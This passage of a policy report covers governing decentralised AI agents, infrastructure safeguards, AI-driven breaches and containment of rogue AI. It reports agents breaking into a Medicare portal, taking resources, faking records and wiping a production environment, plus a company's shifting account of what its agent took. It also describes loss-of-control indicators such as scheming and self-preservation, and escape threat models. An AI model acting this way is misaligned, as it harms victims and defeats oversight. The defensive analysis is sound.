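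Even on a decentralised market, an agent still needs suitable chips and a network connection. The chips' owners pay their electricity bills in ordinary money, so many of them will exchange their cryptocurrency through companies that regulators can reach. The certificates that show a TEE is genuine trace back to the chip's manufacturer, which can stop vouching for a machine. People also maintain the markets' software, and a court can order them to change it if they still have the power to do so.

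These controls slow an agent down and make it more expensive to run. They work much less well if the agent uses hijacked machines, because it then pays no rent and needs no exchange. Public weights combined with stolen computing power are the hardest case for a regulator. This combination doesn't require a blockchain, so Hu and Rong's argument is stronger there than in their own examples.

### Putting the rules into the protocol

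Hu and Rong propose governing decentralised AI by building constraints into protocols, the shared technical rules that software must follow to use a network. This applies Lessig's idea of regulation by architecture to whole populations of agents.

They give two draft standards for Ethereum as early examples. ERC-8004 would create registers of agents' identities, reputations and checked work, and an agent outside the registers couldn't build a reputation or be discovered through them. ERC-8183 would hold a client's payment until an evaluator confirmed that the agent had done the job. A designer could add a rule that blocks the payment if the agent's reputation is too low, so the transaction would fail without anyone having to punish the agent.

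This could make trade between agents safer, but it wouldn't contain a dangerous agent. A registered identity doesn't have to lead to a person, an agent with a bad reputation could register again, and the evaluator might be an accomplice. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the standards govern only agents that choose to use them, and an agent stealing hospital records has no reason to do so. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) checks ERC-8004 and four other agent protocols against six governance requirements, and separates gaps that designers could fill with extensions from gaps that need a new technical layer.

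Somebody would also have to make the designers comply. Hu and Rong would direct rules at the people and firms who build the foundations, including manufacturers of trusted execution environments, certification bodies and the maintainers of blockchain software. This is still command and control, applied one step earlier. They reply that the rule then enforces itself, much as a building code is addressed to the builder but the fire exit serves everyone. That is a real difference, but their proposal implies that many supposedly unaddressable systems depend on someone a government can order.

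Chip manufacturers would be the easiest to regulate because they are few and have a lot to lose. Blockchain maintainers are harder to regulate because they may live in several countries, and the people who run the network's computers can refuse to install an update. Agents could also move to a more permissive chain, as Bitcoin miners moved abroad after China banned mining in 2021. Governments could tell exchanges and hosting companies not to deal with chains that lack the required rules, though the Tornado Cash sanctions suggest this would reduce use without ending it.

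Protocol designers would have considerable power, and few of the people affected would have voted for them. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions:

- Legitimacy: some accepted process must authorise the rules. Votes by token holders are a doubtful substitute for democratic approval because they favour the rich and leave out everyone without tokens.
- Contestability: people must be able to challenge and revise the rules, for instance through upgrade procedures or expiry dates.
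- Transparency: designers must explain the rules' values and trade-offs in language people can read, as well as publishing the code.
- Non-domination: no designer, wealthy token holder or machine operator should be able to use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

The second condition complicates their argument. If people can revise a protocol, a court may be able to order them to do so, which would shrink the incapacitation gap. The gap remains if nobody can revise the protocol, but then mistakes in its design can't be fixed. A repressive government could also seize control of a revision process, so the process would need safeguards such as delays and approval by several independent groups.

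### The case for publishing weights

Nobody can recall open weights, which is a serious objection to publishing them but also part of their value. The June order to Anthropic cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence. A security team running an open-weight model on its own servers could have kept working. Its model would probably have been weaker, and attackers could have used the same one, but its defences would not have depended on a supplier's relations with a government.

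Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without asking its developer. The researchers could remove the safeguards from Meta's model because they had the weights, and others can repeat such a test on the same file years later. A closed developer can change or withdraw its model and choose who studies it.

Competition is another benefit. Hu and Rong observe that companies unable to match the leaders' computing budgets publish weights to attract developers. Customers then have an alternative if a leading company raises its prices or changes its terms. Lidin and colleagues want to go further and open training to people who can't finance a data centre, although the eight B200 GPUs each participant needs are still expensive.

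Developers could provide some of these benefits without publishing the weights, such as by giving independent researchers protected access to them, and a regulator could stop developers from excluding critics. Such access wouldn't help a hospital or a small country that needs to keep working after a supplier withdraws. The case for publication is strongest when a model's abilities are already widely available, because one more copy adds little danger, and weakest when the model would give attackers a new ability before defenders have had time to prepare.

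A government that wants to prevent such a release can order a developer within its jurisdiction to keep the weights private, as Arbel and colleagues suggest. But if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model a month later, the order will have given defenders only an extra month.

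## Protecting critical infrastructure and keeping shutdown affordable

Even if a government can't keep a capable model away from attackers, a hospital or power company can still try to keep the attackers' agents out by controlling access. To be able to switch off the AI systems it has installed itself, it also has to limit its dependence on them, because after a few years its staff may be unable to work without them. That dependence determines whether the last of the five conditions holds, that the consequences of stopping a system are tolerable.

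### Controls at the receiving end

A grid operator whose network is under attack by an AI agent rarely knows who runs the agent, which model it uses or how many copies exist. Controls on the operator's own network work without that information, so they are still useful when the model is freely available or self-sustaining.

The most sensitive systems are operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. A water company can keep these on a separate network from its email and billing, with a guarded gateway between the two. An agent that takes over an employee's email account would still have to get through the gateway to change how much chlorine goes into the water. This separation often fails because someone has added a connection for convenience, such as a link that lets a pump manufacturer make repairs remotely.

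A one-way link is stricter. One common design is an optical fibre with a light source at the plant's end and only a light detector at the other. The plant can send out readings of pressure and flow, but no signal can travel back. But engineers can't use the link to install updates or operate the plant remotely. They may carry updates in on a memory stick, which can also carry malware. A grid operator that has to open breakers at unstaffed substations can't rely on one-way links alone.

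Systems that must accept outside commands need a check on dangerous commands. DeBardeleben argues that the process proposing an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it, and that trust in a system should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. On a power grid, an agent might read meters without approval but need one engineer's approval to reschedule maintenance and two engineers' to disconnect a district. A separate safety controller can block any command outside fixed limits, regardless of who approved it.

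Human approval works only if people have time to think. If an agent proposes 480 changes in an eight-hour shift, one engineer has a minute for each and will probably start approving them by habit. If only the ten changes that are hardest to reverse need approval, the engineer has 48 minutes for each. A second AI model could check all 480, but it may make the same mistakes as the first if both come from the same developer.

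Operators also need a physical disconnect, such as a switch or plug that staff can reach and software can't override. It works even if an agent has taken over every account on the network, but staff need to know in advance what else the disconnect will cut off.

The receiving system should also keep its own logs where the agent can't access them. The developer may have a record of what the agent tried to do, but TechRadar points out that only the victim can see what the commands did.

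### Guidance and binding duties

In December 2025, CISA and agencies in allied countries published guidance on using AI in operational technology. They favour designs that send data out of the control network over designs that let an AI system access that network from outside. They also ask operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to make sure AI systems can fail safely.

In spring 2026, the cybersecurity and intelligence agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance for agents used in critical infrastructure and defence. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the guidance groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The agencies recommend introducing agents in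 small steps, with close monitoring and human oversight. Small steps also limit dependence, because an organisation can check after each one that it could still do the work without the agent.

Other official advice is more basic. Cyber Daily lists recommendations to isolate systems that don't need outside connections, install security fixes faster, and deal with software too old to receive them. The Australian government told its agencies that they don't need the most advanced AI models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. A small hospital or council could act on most of this advice without buying any AI.

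All this guidance is voluntary. The binding duties come mainly from older laws on particular sectors:

- **United States:** The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory security standards for companies that own or operate the high-voltage grid. They must put important control systems behind a defined electronic perimeter, restrict remote access, and report a serious compromise within an hour of identifying it as reportable. Most local distribution networks fall outside these standards.
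- **European Union:** The NIS2 Directive requires member states to impose duties on most medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health. These organisations must manage cyber risks and plan for continuity. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

These duties fall on the infrastructure operator. Noam, in *Into the next generation of digital protection*, defends this approach for resilience, arguing that regulation won't deter attackers who include hundreds of thousands of anonymous people around the world. But an AI developer whose agent breaks into a system is neither anonymous nor hard to deter, and may be the only party that knows about the break-in. In that case, a reporting duty that begins when the victim becomes aware of the break-in won't take effect until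 someone tells the victim.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI model was working on a task about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI intended it to answer such questions from published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

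The agent got the portal's server to carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
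| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident while reviewing past training and tests |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline at 6 pm |
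| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI took about 55 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. Services Australia then took more than five days to close the portal. Its staff rated the incident as low impact, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Australia's home affairs minister later said attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By that estimate, an attacker who had learned of the flaw when OpenAI sent its email could have exploited it before anyone at the agency read the message.

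OpenAI's account of what the agent obtained also changed. In its September email, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), says the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. Both accounts say it did not access individual patients' records. The discrepancy over credentials matters because a stolen password works until the victim replaces it. On 18 September, a briefing for the responsible minister still said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials.

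The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies, with results that depended heavily on each body's defences. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key. A public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales returned internal configuration and logs. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to bypass the access controls failed.

Services Australia couldn't have cut the Medicare portal off from the internet, because the portal's purpose was to serve the public. But the agency could have put the published statistics on a separate server that held nothing else. An agent that broke into that server would then have found mostly data it could already download.

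OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon repeated the apology in person eight days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it first wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

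By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on its review, which used about 7,000 GPUs to go through 50 petabytes of data. An alarm at the time of a break-in would probably have been a much more efficient way to find it.

### Comparing delays in notification

| Incident | Reported delay | What the delay measures |
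|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 84 days | From the breach to telling the government |
| Google, three companies | About four months | From the breach to confirming it |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 72 days | From the false tip to the company noticing it |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 7 days | From the end of the break-in to telling the victim, which had already caught it |
| OpenAI, New South Wales, a later incident | Within 48 hours | The time taken to alert the state government |

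These figures measure different intervals, so they can't be used to rank the companies. But the 48-hour notice suggests that OpenAI could move much faster once it chose to. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors training in real time and notifies affected parties even before it fully understands an incident.

Evidence can also be lost during long delays. According to TechRadar, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Services Australia was still checking its logs on 18 September, 91 days after the breach, to see whether OpenAI's account was complete. An agency with a 90-day limit would already have deleted the records from the morning of the breach. Keeping security logs for a year takes more storage space, but it would cover every delay in the table.

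A legal deadline for reporting would solve only part of the problem. If the law had required OpenAI to notify Australia within 72 hours of documenting the breach, the email would have arrived about 26 days sooner. It would still have come about 58 days after the breach, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach for most of that time. A deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor, or a company could avoid reporting by not looking for breaches. The government also needs a staffed contact point, so a warning doesn't sit in an inbox for a day and a half.

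On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One tells the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) nonetheless present mandatory reporting as settled.

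Officials are also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such incidents. Companies that report incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. That protection would be useful, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep investigating instead of telling the victim.

### Dependence and correlated failure

Closing a statistics portal mostly inconveniences researchers. It would be much harder to switch off an AI system that checks a hospital's prescriptions or helps balance a power grid, even if everyone agreed it was faulty.

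Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls the gradual loss of human control "slow capture", which occurs as organisations rely more on AI, staff lose skills and oversight weakens. This can happen without an agent escaping or resisting. For example, a hospital might stop training pharmacists to do a check because the AI system does it better, and find five years later that nobody can take over.

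The danger is greater when many organisations rely on the same supplier. Suppose each of 20 hospitals has a scheduling system that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, more than one hospital is affected on only about 1.7% of days, and a hospital whose system fails can usually send patients to the others. If all 20 systems use the same model and fail only when that model does, each still fails on one day in 100, but they all fail on the same day and no hospital can take another's patients.

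A backup can have the same weakness as the system it replaces. Two independent systems that each fail on 1% of days will both fail on about one day in 10,000. But if the backup comes from a different software company and runs on the same developer's model as the main system, shutting down that model stops both. A hospital can easily miss this if it looks only at the company name on the contract.

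In the best-known recent failure of a shared component, which did not involve an AI model, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software on 19 July 2024 and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the machines that had already crashed. Noam reports that Delta Air Lines had to reset more than 40,000 servers by hand, cancelled over 5,000 flights, and lost $500 million in five days.

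The figure comes from Delta's chief executive, who had reason to emphasise the damage. Delta also suffered more than its competitors, probably in part because of its own systems and recovery procedures. Even so, the outage gives a rough measure of what one faulty component can cost one customer, and it shows that recovery can take far longer than correcting the original fault.

If an AI model were stopped, computers would keep running without it, so the damage might build up more slowly, but the stop could last much longer. The June order kept Fable 5 from the public for about 18 days. An airline that lost $100 million a day for 18 days would lose $1.8 billion, although it would probably find a workaround sooner.

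### Preparing to do without an AI system

**Manual fallback** means keeping enough trained people and usable records to do the essential work by hand. Suppose an AI system checks 1,200 prescriptions a day, and a pharmacist can check 20 an hour for seven hours. The hospital would need nine pharmacists to replace the system. If it has kept only three, they can check 420 a day, so the hospital should decide in advance which patients come first. The pharmacists also need regular practice and access to patients' records that doesn't depend on the AI system.

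**Staged shutdown** gives people time to take over. A hospital could do it in this order:

1. Remove the system's authority to act, but let it keep giving advice.
2. Stop giving it new tasks, and have staff take over unfinished ones.
3. Switch off the less urgent services and check that the manual procedures are coping.
4. Switch off the rest.

A staged shutdown suits a model that is merely faulty or that a government has ordered off the market. It is risky if an agent is attacking the hospital's systems, because each stage gives the agent more time. In that case, staff may have to go straight to the last step and accept the disruption.

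Operators also need to restart systems in stages. Noam reports that during a 2023 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, many services came back online at once and overwhelmed other systems, causing them to fail.

**Substitute suppliers** let a customer switch to another company's model. The customer has to test the substitute beforehand, because a different model may misread its instructions or give answers in a form its software can't use. The other suppliers may also lack the capacity to serve everyone. Suppose one AI provider handles 40% of demand and has to stop, while its competitors handle the other 60% and are running at 80% of their capacity. They have room for another 15% of demand, which is less than two-fifths of the first provider's work. Regulators could agree in advance that hospitals and utilities would get this capacity before shopping assistants do. A hospital could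 also keep a smaller open-weight model on its own servers for essential tasks, though it would have to maintain the hardware.

Operators can test whether these measures work by rehearsing a shutdown. Netflix built a tool called Chaos Monkey that randomly breaks parts of its systems so that its engineers get better at repairing them. A hospital can't experiment so freely, but it could turn off an AI system during a quiet shift and be ready to turn it back on if the staff struggle. The test might show that a supposedly independent backup uses the same model as the system it is meant to replace.

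A written plan is weaker evidence of readiness. According to the Australian National Audit Office, 82% of central government bodies reported having an incident response plan. But when the office examined Services Australia in 2024, two years before the Medicare breach, it found the agency poorly placed to keep working or recover after a major cyber incident, according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

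### Who should pay

Backups, spare staff and drills are expensive and may go unused for years. Noam argues that companies will therefore spend too little on them. Digital suppliers usually accept no liability for the wider losses a failure causes. Private insurers avoid the risk because nobody can estimate how likely a large failure is or how much damage it would do.

Suppose a fallback costs a hospital $2 million a year, and the hospital expects one serious outage every ten years. If each outage would cost the hospital $5 million, the fallback saves it at most $500,000 a year on average, so the hospital has no financial reason to buy one. If each outage would also cost patients and neighbouring hospitals $20 million, the total average loss is $2.5 million a year. The fallback is then worth having, but most of the benefit goes to the patients and neighbouring hospitals, who aren't paying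 for it.

Noam concludes that AI resilience is a public responsibility. He proposes that governments require recovery plans, redundancy and regular stress tests for critical systems, and perhaps provide public backup facilities. He is less enthusiastic about licensing AI software before release because he thinks licensing is too slow for products that change so often. He also observes that the EU AI Act gives resilience little attention. The Act states that the robustness of high-risk systems "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which makes backups optional.

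His case for requiring resilience is convincing, but some of his other proposals have problems. He suggests that liability could start lenient and might never cover catastrophic damage, because full liability would discourage innovation. Such limits would weaken suppliers' incentives to prevent the shared failures that do the most harm. He also proposes government insurance of last resort and cites flood insurance as a model, but the American flood programme has had to borrow billions of dollars from the Treasury, and cheap cover can encourage people to build where floods are likely. AI insurance would therefore need higher premiums for customers without a tested fallback.

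Noam also wants AI systems to be able to communicate and help one another in a crisis. This could speed up recovery, but each new connection gives an attacker or a fault another way to spread. More broadly, he hopes protective AI will be the best answer to harmful AI. The CrowdStrike failure is a reason for caution, because the component that failed was itself a security product. Protective AI would be safer if critical services didn't all buy it from one supplier.

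Each party could pay for the part of the risk it controls. Developers would pay for monitoring, prompt notice and gradual shutdown. Profitable customers would pay for their own staff and drills, since they keep the savings from automation. Public money would be most useful for rural hospitals and small water companies, which provide essential services but may be unable to afford a backup system. The public would still pay some of these costs through higher bills.

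### Physical and mathematical limits

Gruetzemacher addresses a more extreme danger, an AI system capable enough to defeat ordinary security. Drawing on research at RAND, he argues that defenders can rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around, so they don't have to outsmart the system. For example, no program can send a command through an unplugged cable. Trying every possible 128-bit encryption key would take 2¹²⁸ guesses (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), or around 10 trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second.

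He gives two examples of how to use such limits. Autonomous robots could need regular cryptographic codes from machines that people control, much like the permission codes proposed for AI chips. Large power facilities could keep a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass over a network, and require two people to authorise a restart. An attacker would then have to use less reliable methods, such as persuading a person to help, which give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

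Flaws in the equipment that relies on these limits weaken the protection they provide. An attacker doesn't have to guess an encryption key if a badly designed chip leaks it or an employee can be tricked into using it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his examples need much more technical detail, that experts would have to keep extending the list of protections, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work. Many of the measures would also have limited effect unless countries adopted them widely.

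Gruetzemacher's other models are circuit breakers, which stop a process automatically when it passes a set limit. American stock exchanges suspend trading after a steep fall in prices, and nuclear reactors shut down when conditions become unsafe. He thinks AI circuit breakers should disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. This makes sense for a trading program, but disconnecting a system in an intensive care unit isn't necessarily safe.

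Nuclear power also shows that a system can need support after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but their fuel still needed cooling. The tsunami then disabled most of the backup generators, which shared a vulnerability to flooding, and three reactor cores melted.

Gruetzemacher's most useful argument is that leaders are more likely to order a drastic stop if they know that supplies of food, medicines and electricity will last, so preparing for the disruption makes the order more credible. He adds that such preparation might deter an AI system from trying to take control. This claim is much more speculative, since it assumes that the system weighs the risk of failure and believes the threat.

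Making shutdown less disruptive would also make it easier to misuse. If officials know that hospitals can manage for a month without a model, they may be quicker to order it shut down for a weak or political reason. But leaving patients unprotected to make officials hesitate would also expose those patients to harm when a supplier goes bankrupt or a model fails by accident.

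## Responding to a system that has already spread across networks

Stockpiles and trained staff give responders more time in an emergency, but someone still has to stop the AI system that caused it. In July 2026 OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face at any moment by halting inference. Stopping a model would be much harder for officials if copies were running on thousands of machines without their owners' knowledge. Nobody has reported such a case yet, so the evidence comes from a tabletop exercise, a few technical studies and two long campaigns against ordinary malware.

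Gruetzemacher orders the response roughly as computer security teams already do: detect the incident, verify it, contain it, remove the threat and recover. Verification has to include attribution, or working out who or what is responsible.

### Detecting the incident

A spreading system could cause damaging incidents for weeks before anyone realised they were connected. In a 2025 RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments and developers had no common framework for recognising a loss of control. There was no consensus on which abilities could lead to one or which warning signs mattered most. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently outside testing.

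Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's staff faced a small version of this problem in June, when they saw an alert and let the test continue. The stakes would be higher for a government, which could disconnect hospitals over a false alarm if it declared an emergency too early. The study recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting, set up protected channels for employees to raise concerns, and track compute. Developers should rehearse their procedures for raising the alarm.

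*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. The threshold for reporting would be very low, since an incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the developer's case that its system is safe for national security. If OpenAI had claimed that its test agents couldn't reach the internet, it would have had to report in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The agency would also receive many reports of minor faults, and would need enough staff to distinguish them from serious incidents.

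China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, the think tank CNAS (2025) judged that the government's AI Action Plan was still a high-level blueprint that left open how officials would carry it out and under what authority.

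The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from February 2026, borrows a warning method from intelligence agencies. It lists seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal
- gradual drift in behaviour

Warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any of these behaviours. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research, and at level 3 it appears consistently across several real deployments. At level 5, controls have broken down and corrective measures don't work.

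This scale mostly measures how common a behaviour has become, so it is better for following a trend than for choosing an immediate response. The Hugging Face incident, for example, is hard to place on the scale. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but the agents took resources without permission, faked records and harmed an outside company, which are features of level 4.

### What outsiders could observe

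People outside governments and AI companies can also look for signs of trouble. For Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, the starting point was open-source intelligence, the practice of drawing conclusions from publicly available information. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of observable trace. They would start with three methods:

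- **Published conversations.** Users often post their exchanges with AI systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has already used such posts to document hundreds of incidents of concerning behaviour.
- **Infrastructure records.** Public logs list the encryption certificates that websites obtain, and other databases record which internet addresses a domain name has pointed to. An agent setting up a series of new servers might leave the same pattern in both.
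- **Comparing accounts with actions.** An investigator checks what a system tells its operator against what it has actually done.

Bollinger and colleagues say that outsiders could use all three without help from AI developers or intelligence agencies. But they rate the feasibility of spotting replication across infrastructure as low unless a regulator provides access to private data. Replication is the trace that matters most once a system has spread.

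The specialists had the most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the leading models, because an agent has to call a model at every step. But only somebody with access to the network can see most of that traffic, and a stolen model running on a thief's own server wouldn't produce any. They also thought investigators should look for agents that do far more than a task requires. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the whole production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Round-the-clock activity is much weaker evidence because it is easy to mimic.

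Bollinger and colleagues don't expect open sources to reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. When they published in June 2026, they had no confirmed incident on which to test their methods. The Hugging Face attack now offers a partial test, because researchers know when the agents were active and could check whether public records from those days would have revealed them.

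### Working out who is responsible

RAND explored the importance of attribution in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025, each with different players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the others were mostly policy analysts. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

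In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and similar attacks were reported worldwide. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, RAND told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through digital systems around the world and had begun taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

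The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI system | Lock down networks quickly to stop the spread | Essential partner |

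A president can't easily mobilise against China while asking it to help secure the world's networks, so misattributing an attack could rule out the right response. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed players towards more aggressive and disruptive action, which suggests that in a real crisis the committee might feel the most pressure to act when it had the least information.

Players identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down selected ones. Members of one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials might have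 no safe way to coordinate. Two groups discussed whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspect machines. Some players saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

An exercise like this can expose gaps in a plan, but it is a poor guide to what a real committee would do. RAND revealed the culprit after a week of game time, so the players never had to identify it themselves. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect the attack to its own agents, even though it had the agents' files. If a stolen model carried out an attack, investigators might have no developer's records to search.

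### Limiting the spread

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect no more than one facility, such as a data centre. Class 1 includes closing whole cloud regions, cutting parts of the network and disabling robots. Class 2 means shutting down power or other critical infrastructure over wide areas, and could deprive billions of people of medical care, food and water. He expects disruption to jump sharply between measures limited to one data centre and the next step up, because a system that has spread beyond a single site has probably reached many.

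A capable system that has escaped is easiest to stop early, when it may still depend on a few machines that investigators can identify, and suspending some cloud accounts might be enough. If the number of copies doubled every three days, a government that took 12 days to agree on a response would face 16 times as many.

Officials who act fast have weaker evidence, and Gruetzemacher would handle this differently depending on the cause. When automated systems have triggered one another by accident, a circuit breaker can separate them immediately, and staff can reset it after a false alarm. When a system is actively resisting, officials should escalate in stages and keep each measure in place until they verify that the system is under control. Class 2 measures would need very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. But officials may not know in the first few hours whether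 they are dealing with an accident or an adversary. The measures that the RAND players would take in any case are probably the best place to start.

### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He deliberately does not assess whether local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing up networks, would work, or whether the AI could be deterred or persuaded.

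**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces a pulse that causes sudden voltages in wires on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor 1 cm long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field about tenfold, so the same conductor would pick up about 50 volts. Data centres may have similar protection, so the pulse might not destroy the computers running the AI system.

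One detonation can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering 10% of that, or 15 million square kilometres, at that strength would take about 150 detonations, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover.

For this to be worth doing, Vermeer argues, four things would have to be true:

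1. The pulse does enough damage to the electronics the AI depends on.
2. The United States has enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them.
3. The pulse hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers don't mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If officials knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power instead.

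**Shutting down the internet** would be intended to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

- Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest carriers withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those carriers are probably outside the United States, and Washington would need control of nearly all of them.
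- The domain name system turns names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States. If the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies expired. A capable AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses.
- Engineers could physically disconnect the busiest exchange points, where networks meet, and groups of undersea cables. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges along with key cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, however, as well as satellites and private links, so some routes would survive.

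Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

Vermeer describes two hypothetical, specialised AI tools for fighting a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. The hunter/killer could run on whole data centres while its target scavenged for resources, but restrictions that kept it under human control might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

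Releasing one program to remove another has a discouraging precedent in ordinary malware. The Welchia worm, released in 2003, deleted the Blaster worm from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's fix, but its own traffic slowed or disrupted many networks. A similar program that could adapt its behaviour might do much more damage if it went wrong.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against a globally distributed AI, although he considers specialised AI more promising than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown. He wants governments to plan together in advance so that they can coordinate local and national action, but he emphasises prevention most. His case against the pulse is convincing. He is more tentative about the internet shutdown, and his doubts rest largely on the assumption that the AI is clever enough to find other routes, whereas a less capable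 system might fail without domain names.

Very few researchers work on this problem. Vermeer also co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report, and Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper. Agreement among the three works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

### Removing the copies

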